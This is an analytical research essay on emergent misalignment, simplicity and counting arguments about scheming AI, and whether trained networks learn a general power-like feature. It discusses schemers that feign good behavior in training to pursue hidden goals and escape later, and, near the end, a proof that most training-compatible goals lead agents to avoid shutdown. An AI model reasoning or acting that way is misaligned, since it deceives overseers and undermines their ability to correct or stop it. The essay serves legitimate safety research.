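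*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examined a 14-billion-parameter language model before any such fine-tuning. The model read each text twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. Since the text was identical, the difference in internal activity came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted four directions of difference in each of four domains. On a scale where 1 means identical, the directions from different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

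This structure mattered for fine-tuning. Nadaf compared three models that other researchers had fine-tuned separately, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Fine-tuning had shifted their internal activity in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind. When Nadaf blocked the shared directions during fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

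The blocking was imprecise, because the model also stopped learning the narrow behavior it was being taught. The model may have lost the ability to represent a bad adviser of any kind. All the measurements come from one model that had already been trained to follow instructions, so they don't show whether the structure came from the original training on text or from the later instruction training.

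One reason people give for expecting shared features is parameter volume: many weight settings might produce the shared structure, making it easy to reach. If so, the loss might be unusually flat along the directions in weight space that carry this structure. Nadaf found no flat directions, and the loss curved about seven times as steeply along these directions as along random ones. This result describes only the neighborhood of one trained model, but it does not support the idea that extra volume explains the sharing.

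If every domain strengthens the same general tendency, spreading the data over more domains might strengthen it further. Nadaf spread a fixed amount of harmful data over four domains and compared the result with the sum of four changes learned separately. The mixed training had about 11% more effect than the sum on the main measure, the probability of misaligned answers, but less effect on a fuller measure that also took account of the good answers. Variety therefore strengthened the shared structure only slightly, if at all.

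Other researchers have found the same kind of convergence in the weights. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that fine-tuning on different narrow harmful datasets changes a model's weights in similar directions. Models with weights partway between those of two fine-tuned models are also coherent and broadly misaligned, as one would expect if both datasets had led to much the same solution.

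How much a model's computations are shared across domains seems to depend on how well it knows the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial tasks that each appeared in five domains. The researchers fine-tuned a model to misbehave in one domain and measured how far the misbehavior spread to the others. It spread furthest on the tasks that the model had performed most accurately before fine-tuning. The paper suggests that a model may use the same computations across domains for a task it has learned well, and rely on more domain-specific behavior for one it has learned poorly.

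If reinforcement learning works in a similar way, the best candidate for a power-like feature is a concept of resources or options that a language model already has and uses well. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that training on separate narrow tasks can draw on one existing structure, but in those experiments the structure is the model's representation of who is speaking. It remains open whether rewards for collecting keys and coins would also draw on a single existing structure.

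### Where networks learn many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models combine many simple rules of thumb, each of which slightly raises the probability of certain answers. The study found no sign of a general method, even though a short one exists that works for all numbers and training text contains a great many sums. This result is hard to reconcile with the expectation that networks learn one general rule rather than many narrow ones.

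Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of individual units with activity from a different problem and watched how the answer changed. In one of the models, about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to explain most of its performance. They matched 91% of these units to a recognizable rule. One unit, for example, becomes active in subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. When the answer is 158, no single rule determines it, but enough of them raise the probability of 158 for the model to produce it.

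To check that the network relies on these rules, the researchers switched off all the units that follow one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applies, and by less on other problems. It didn't fall further because several other rules still supported each answer.

Even these narrow parts are partly shared. For each of the four operations, about 45% of the important units mattered for that operation alone, and the rest also mattered for at least one other. A shared unit may simply detect that a number is even, which is useful in both addition and multiplication. Such a unit would describe the input, like the features in Johnston and Fusi's networks.

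Nikankin and colleagues used saved copies of one model from different points in training to test whether its rules of thumb were a stage on the way to a general method, or late corrections to one. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, already relied on rules of thumb. Switching off 25 relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every later stage as well. The rules that remained at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution in each copy. So the model built up its rules gradually and showed no sign of an earlier or competing general method.

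This counts against a strong version of the argument from description length, on which training finds the shortest rule that fits. Networks can still learn general methods, as the small transformers that Varma and colleagues trained only on modular addition did. The method taught in school works digit by digit, and it may have been hard for these language models to learn because they read a number such as 226 as a single symbol. Nikankin and colleagues note that models which read one digit at a time might behave differently. A value network could face a similar obstacle if its inputs make resources in different games look unrelated.

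An older study shows that even a single goal in a single game can have many separate parts. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyzed the maze network that learned to head for the top-right corner instead of the cheese. They moved the cheese and collected about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It went to the cheese in 71.4% of them. A formula based on three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice depended partly on the situation. For instance, the network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close. Its behavior resembles Kokotajlo's "if-else compromises" more than the pursuit of one abstract goal.

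In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a small map of the maze that records one kind of information. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity of these 11 channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the network's most likely move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese in the second maze was in the same place. Changing one of the layer's 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the network to a different part of the maze. But moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the researchers conclude that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese that they didn't find.

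One tracker would have been enough for this task, but ordinary training doesn't directly penalize extra units, and it produced at least eleven. These eleven channels could be counted as eleven features or as one feature stored in eleven places.

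## Does the case for a power-like feature resemble counting arguments about scheming?

Whether the maze network has eleven cheese trackers or one depends on how we count, and an older debate about scheming has a similar problem. Some researchers expect training to produce schemers because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behavior, or because a schemer's goal can be simpler. The usual case for a power-like feature shares most of the weaknesses of these arguments. It also lacks their main strength, which is that a huge variety of goals could motivate scheming. "Resources and options" is only one of many quantities that predict reward.

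### Two arguments for expecting schemers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, discusses a counting argument that goes roughly like this:

1. To earn high reward without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal, such as doing what its developers ask.
2. Almost any goal that extends beyond training can motivate scheming. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run has a reason to behave well now, so that it has the power to make them later. So does a model that wants gold coins or mathematical proofs.
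3. More of the possible models that earn high reward are therefore schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the counting argument. It holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have reason to think that training avoids them all. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs capable of it.

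The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger combines counting with simplicity in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He assumes that training is so varied that every model that does well understands exactly what its developers want. An honest model and a schemer then behave identically in training, so which one results depends only on training's inductive biases, its tendencies to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The cross-weights raise the same kind of question, since reward doesn't determine them either.

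Hubinger borrows an analogy in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says. Blaise Pascal cares about something else, perhaps mathematics, but follows the Bible to stay out of hell. There is essentially only one Christ, because there is only one way to have all of God's values. There are more Luthers, because people can identify the same text in different ways, and far more Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything.

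Hubinger then changes the measure. He divides a model into a world model, a procedure for pursuing goals, and the goal itself. The first two parts should be much the same in every model, so he compares only the simplest goal of each kind. A Christ needs a full description of what the developers want, a Luther needs a description of exactly where to find it, and a Pascal needs only something like "gold coins in the long run". The first two descriptions get longer as the developers' wishes get more complicated, but the third stays the same. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) similarly warns that human values may involve many special rules and edge cases, so training may settle on something simpler and dangerous even when the data fully specify the right behavior.

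Hubinger presents the comparison of simplest goals as a more concrete version of the count, but the two can disagree. Suppose training picks each goal with a probability that halves for every extra bit in its description. If n different goals each take L bits, their combined weight is:

n × 2^(−L) = 2^(−(L − log₂ n))

Having 1,000 goals of the same length therefore adds as much weight as making a single goal about 10 bits shorter. Suppose the one honest goal takes 30 bits, and so does each of 1,000 goals that motivate scheming. Comparing the simplest goal of each kind gives a tie, but adding up the weights favors scheming by 1,000 to 1. Comparing the simplest goals is a good shortcut only when few other goals are nearly as short.

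A third measure, speed, favors an honest model over a schemer. A schemer has to work out that good behavior now will lead to gold coins later, and Hubinger concedes that these extra steps make it slower. So even in his analysis, whether training favors a schemer depends on how strongly it selects for speed.

### How much does a simpler goal save?

Carlsmith complains that discussions of this subject are often vague about what "simple" means, and separates three meanings:

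- Rewriting simplicity is the length of the program you would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python.
- Parameter simplicity is how few of its weights the network uses to encode the algorithm.
- Trivial simplicity just means being more probable in advance. If any of a town's 1,000 people could be the murderer, "a man did it" is simpler in this sense than "a man with brown hair and a dog did it".

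Rewriting simplicity is a kind of description length, so it depends on the choice of language. Carlsmith prefers parameter simplicity because weights are a resource that training has to allocate. An algorithm that uses fewer weights leaves more for other purposes, which could raise the reward.

Trivial simplicity just means being probable, so it can't explain why anything is probable. As Sterkenburg points out, any method of prediction corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so every learner is biased toward simplicity in some sense.

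Carlsmith next estimates how many weights a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million weights on average. If a schemer could do without the concept of honesty, it would save at most about a millionth of its capacity.

But to fool its developers, a schemer has to understand honesty, helpfulness and reward about as well as an honest model does. The only possible saving is in the extra capacity needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but it's not clear that someone who understands both needs more capacity to pursue it than to pursue pleasure.

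People sometimes attribute this extra complexity to a pointer, a short instruction meaning "go for that". Some pointers could be shorter than others. Suppose the model stores its concepts in a numbered list, with pleasure at position 15 and *wabi-sabi* at position 125,355. Writing the first number takes 4 bits and the second takes 17. But Carlsmith notes that this example assumes a particular storage system, and that we would still need to explain why concepts that are simple to represent should also be simple to point to.

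Even then, the saving is limited. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a quadrillion), a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them. If the labels are reasonably efficient, the simplest honest goal has a label of average length, and each bit takes one weight, then a schemer saves at most about 50 weights out of a trillion, or one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity.

By the same reasoning, a power-like feature saves very little. When every concept took 20 bits to refer to, one shared concept was 380 bits shorter than twenty narrow ones. At one weight per bit, the network would save 380 weights, or about one in every 2.6 billion of its weights. Such a small saving seems very unlikely to raise the reward noticeably.

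Yet 50 bits can be an enormous advantage. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, a goal 50 bits shorter is about a quadrillion times as likely, and a feature 380 bits shorter is about 10¹¹⁴ times as likely. Carlsmith thinks Hubinger has something like this halving in mind, but doesn't take it for granted himself. So a difference in bits may be negligible or decisive, depending on how strongly training favors shorter descriptions. Anyone who treats the shared concept's 380 bits as decisive has to show that training picks features roughly in proportion to 2^(−length). The twenty-task example gives little support for this, because the rules with the longer description sometimes took up more parameter volume.

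Carlsmith also asks what a strong preference for simplicity would predict. Suppose "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal for a model with a detailed understanding of physics. If training selected only for simplicity, regardless of how the model developed, it should produce schemers that want to maximize hydrogen, even if the training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this. Goals that came up often in training may be simpler for the model to adopt, but those include reward and the goal the developers intended.

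This reply also weakens the case for a power-like feature. Resources matter in nearly every task, which could make "resources" an easy concept for a network to use, but "what this task requires" matters in every task and probably matters more than resources do.

### Would the same argument predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. An overfitted network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Doing well on new examples requires computing a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitted network can do almost anything outside its training data. More functions overfit than generalize, so by the parody's reasoning, we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

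They illustrate this with an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these functions fit the 992 training problems perfectly. The share of those that get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard software to calculate, yet trained networks generalize. Counting functions would also lead us to expect wider networks to generalize worse, because they can represent more functions, but they usually generalize better.

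Training can also reach solutions that generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks fit their training data almost perfectly but were right less than 53% of the time on a test where guessing would give 50%. They were often close in weight space to networks that ordinary training found, one of which scored 98.5%.

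Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments about scheming fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favor any of them. We can trust this rule with dice because manufacturers design them to land equally often on each side. If we applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to balance on their corners. Belrose and Pope reject the principle, conclude that almost nothing is left of the case for scheming, and put the probability of scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

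They also parody the simplicity argument. An overfitted network could give the same answer to every new question, which is simpler than answering correctly, so a preference for simplicity should also lead to overfitting. This parody is less convincing because, as Carlsmith points out in his reply, a network that fits its training data and then switches to a constant answer needs both rules and a way to switch between them, so it isn't obviously simple.

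### Counting functions or counting programs

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. His example is fitting a set of points that lie on a straight line. A great many programs compute that line, because anyone can take the shortest one and add useless code to it. It is therefore a mistake to count only one way to learn the line but many ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

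For example, suppose all programs are 100 bits long. If the line needs 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs compute it. If a particular way of memorizing the points needs 90 bits, only 2¹⁰ programs compute it. As many programs compute the line as compute 2⁷⁰ of these memorizing rules combined. We can therefore predict that networks generalize if we count programs, even though we would predict that they overfit if we counted functions.

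Counting and simplicity are nearly equivalent in this setting. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay gives the example of a program that contains only "the goal is", followed by whatever random bits come next. This program is shorter than one that goes on to specify helpfulness, and it covers far more goals.

Another reader asked why the number of possibilities still matters once simplicity determines their weights. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly all the possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time. The answer was that you multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probabilities. That is correct, but the probabilities then have to come from something other than the count.

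It is also unclear whether programs are the right things to count. Belrose objected that training adjusts the weights of a neural network whose size and wiring are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger agreed that counting weight settings would be better but said nobody understands them well enough to do it. Another critic pointed out that the talk's claim that there is only one Christ makes no sense for weight settings, because countless settings can produce the same behavior. Hubinger answered that the talk had been informal.

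### What generalization does and doesn't tell us

Carlsmith thinks the failure of the overfitting argument gives us little evidence about scheming. Suppose you know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. You would think it likely that he went to a Chinese restaurant. You then learn that he played golf last week, even though the town has a thousand movie theaters and only a hundred golf courses. Counting the options would have misled you about how he spends his leisure time, but that gives you little evidence about what he likes to eat.

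To rule out scheming, we would need to know which property makes training avoid overfitting, and whether schemers lack it. If the property is simplicity, we still have to ask whether schemers are simple. Belrose and Pope offer more specific reasons to think training disfavors schemers. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer has to change its behavior abruptly when it notices a chance to escape.

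Carlsmith's distinction matters for power-like features too. An overfitted network fails on new examples of the kind it trained on, but a schemer doesn't. A network that would value coins in a maze doesn't fail on such examples either, because its training mazes contain no coins. We therefore can't infer networks' cross-weights from evidence that they generalize well to similar examples.

A small amount of the right data can make a large difference, however. One participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay points to a later result from the CoinRun experiment, in which the agent had learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this. Countless strange rules would also have fit those levels, but the agent learned to go for the coin. By analogy, a few mazes with worthless coins might be enough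 to teach a network to ignore coins in mazes. Testing this would be easy, and the result would be more informative than a count of the rules that fit.

### Bertrand's paradox

A post from May 2026 uses a puzzle about circles to show why the choice of what to count matters. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Then draw a random chord, a straight line from one point on the circle to another. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three reasonable answers:

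| How to choose the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the circle | With one point at a corner of the triangle, the other falls on the opposite third of the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | The point is in the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the middle of the chord | The point is in a central circle with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

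Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord. The post argues that counting an AI's possible goals has the same problem. It compares describing a complicated mind by its goal to drawing the round Earth on a flat map, which can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

One reader objected that human-friendly goals would be rare under nearly any reasonable description of the possibilities. The author replied that evolution readily produces legs, even though perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Something can be rare among the possibilities without being a rare result of the process that selects from them. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the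 count reflects how training works.

The twenty-task example has its own version of the paradox, because the meaning of "a typical network that fits" can change while the training data stay the same. Consider the average worth of a coin in a maze without keys, taken over all the networks that fit the training data. If we draw weights from a bell curve centered on zero, the average is 0 for a linear network but about 0.32 for a very wide layer of ReLUs. If we instead train the ReLU network by gradient descent from small starting weights, it is about 0.26.

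The two researchers who argued in December 2025 that new tasks favor general motivations faced a similar objection. They had listed counting as a reason to expect schemers rather than reward-seekers, because so many long-term goals lead to scheming. A reader replied that a counting argument is valid only if it starts from the neural network's prior, which is how probable each outcome is before training, given the network's design and starting weights. The researchers treat counting as one consideration among several. They suggest, for instance, that speed may favor reward-seekers, which don't need to reason about long-term goals.

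*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) rates the chance that training will produce undesirable long-term goals as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending partly on inductive biases. It mentions a bias toward learning robust, high-level concepts, since goals expressed in such concepts would carry over to longer time spans.

### Sliding from one measure to another

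The case for a power-like feature often switches between measures of simplicity, as Hubinger's argument does. Someone might argue that one concept is shorter to describe than twenty, so it needs fewer weights, so more weight settings produce it, so gradient descent finds it first. Each step can fail in the twenty-task example. The shared rule is shorter in a programming language, but it needs 40 connections, as many as the narrow rules. In a very wide layer, it takes up less parameter volume than the narrow rules. When the tasks and their outputs are separate, the network doesn't learn it any sooner.

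The steps would be safe if all these measures were rough indicators of one underlying property. Carlsmith calls this view "simplicity realism" and suspects that many discussions assume it without saying so. He grants that it may have some merit, because different measures often agree, but he doesn't want to rely on it.

It also matters whether we measure the simplicity of a feature alone or of the whole system around it. According to the December 2025 argument, people usually mean the simplicity of the goal alone, not of all the weights involved in acting on it. A schemer also has to reason about when to behave well and when to stop, which Carlsmith thinks could take additional weights. Comparing "options" with a list of twenty resources likewise leaves out the work of recognizing options in each game and correcting the estimate where it is wrong.

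### Why counting favors scheming but not a power-like feature

Counting helps the case for scheming because many different goals would lead to it. A model whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is gold coins would both scheme, so their probabilities add up. A power-like feature is a much more specific outcome, and a network that instead learns "nearly done", "what this task requires" or "the number on the score counter" has not learned one.

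Kokotajlo objects that resources are only one of many proxies for reward. Suppose 1,000 single concepts predict return equally well in all the tasks, and the network can refer to each equally easily. The network then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of learning the power-like one. To have an even chance against the other 999 combined, the power-like concept would need a description about 10 bits shorter than theirs. If 1,000 goals motivate scheming, their number gives scheming the same 10-bit advantage.

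Counting also helps the case for narrow rules, because many different sets of them can fit the same data. In an earlier calculation, each game put eight kinds of thing on the screen, so a set of twenty narrow rules, one per game, took 60 bits, compared with 20 bits for one abstract concept. If each bit halves the probability, any one set of narrow rules is 2⁴⁰ times less likely than the abstract concept. But suppose that four of the eight things in each game predict return equally well, such as the keys, the open doors, the distance to the exit and the score. Then 4²⁰ different sets of narrow rules fit the data. Since 4²⁰ equals 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, the sets together are exactly as likely as the abstract concept. If more than four things predict return in each game, some set of narrow rules is more likely than the abstract concept, although any particular set is still very unlikely.

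Someone could respond by widening the category to include every roughly power-like quantity, such as money, free moves, spare time, influence over others, or the number of reachable outcomes over various time spans. Counting eight equally short versions instead of one would gain the category 3 bits. But these quantities can lead to different predictions in new situations, as the total of all resources and the largest single amount did, so we learn less from knowing that the network's feature belongs to the wider category.

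Carlsmith warns about a similar confusion in discussions of scheming. When people call schemers' goals simple, they sometimes mean that training could easily produce one of the many such goals, not that any particular one is simple. Likewise, the network could be likely to learn some shared feature even if each particular one is improbable.

Reward also constrains a value feature far more than it constrains a schemer's goal. A capable schemer could want hydrogen and still earn high reward in a game about gold coins, because it would work out that collecting coins serves its purpose. Its goal can therefore be almost anything. A value function does no such reasoning, so its features have to predict the return themselves. A feature that tracked hydrogen would predict the return badly, and training would replace it. Schemers look both simple and numerous when their goal is left blank for random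 bits to fill in, but this approach doesn't work for a value feature.

A power-like feature could still contribute to scheming by another route. Hubinger also considers the case where the outcome depends heavily on the path training takes. A model first picks up rough proxies for what its developers want, such as a liking for gold coins, and later learns how training works. Gradient descent could then improve the model's performance just by extending one of those proxies into the long term, because a model with a long-term goal of getting coins has a reason to do what its developers want for now. After that, the proxy no longer affects the reward, so training puts little pressure on it to change.

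If the model had already come to value resources for their own sake, resources could be the proxy that becomes its long-term goal. The number of possible goals would then matter much less than what the model happened to value when it began to understand its training. But this explanation works equally well for a model that valued gold coins, so it gives no reason to expect a power-like feature.

### Power as a means to other goals

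One counting argument concerns power directly. In it, two AI safety researchers extend the theorems of Turner and colleagues to trained agents. They define the training-compatible goals as all the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. In CoinRun, these include rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. They assume that the agent ends up with a randomly chosen goal from this set.

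Now suppose the agent is in an unfamiliar situation where it can either let itself be shut down or carry on, and that in training it never encountered any of the states it can reach from there. We can then swap the rewards of those states without affecting its behavior in training, so the new goal is still compatible. If shutdown is the best choice under the original goal, we can swap its reward with that of a state the agent can return to again and again. The agent gets the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the other one repeatedly, so it now prefers to carry on.

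If there are n suitable states for the swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. The agent also has to give enough weight to the future. For example, if it needs three steps to reach a state and can then stay there forever, the swap works only when the discount factor γ is above about 0.62.

Turner, whose theorems the proof builds on, objected that a trained network's goals aren't a random draw from this set. Most reward functions that fit the maze network's training place no special value on the cheese or the top-right corner in new mazes, yet the network headed for one or the other. Turner had predicted this by assuming that the network would come to seek things that had obviously coincided with reward. The researchers agreed that the set of compatible goals generally doesn't predict a network's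 behavior in new situations, but maintained that it can still predict a tendency to seek power.

Even if they are right, their claim differs from the one about a power-like feature. The agent in their proof avoids shutdown because that serves whatever goal it has, and it needs no internal quantity that tracks power. Similarly, an agent that valued only keys would collect coins in a maze where coins could buy keys and ignore them in a maze where they couldn't. An agent with a large cross-weight for coins would expect them to raise its return in both mazes.

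If training also picks value functions at random, a power-like feature is extremely unlikely. Suppose each of the 380 cross-weights is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The chance that all of them are positive, so that every resource counts as good in every task, is 1 in 2³⁸⁰, or about 1 in 10¹¹⁴. So random choice among everything that fits the training data can make an agent likely to seek power as a means, even though its value function almost certainly contains nothing like a general measure of power.
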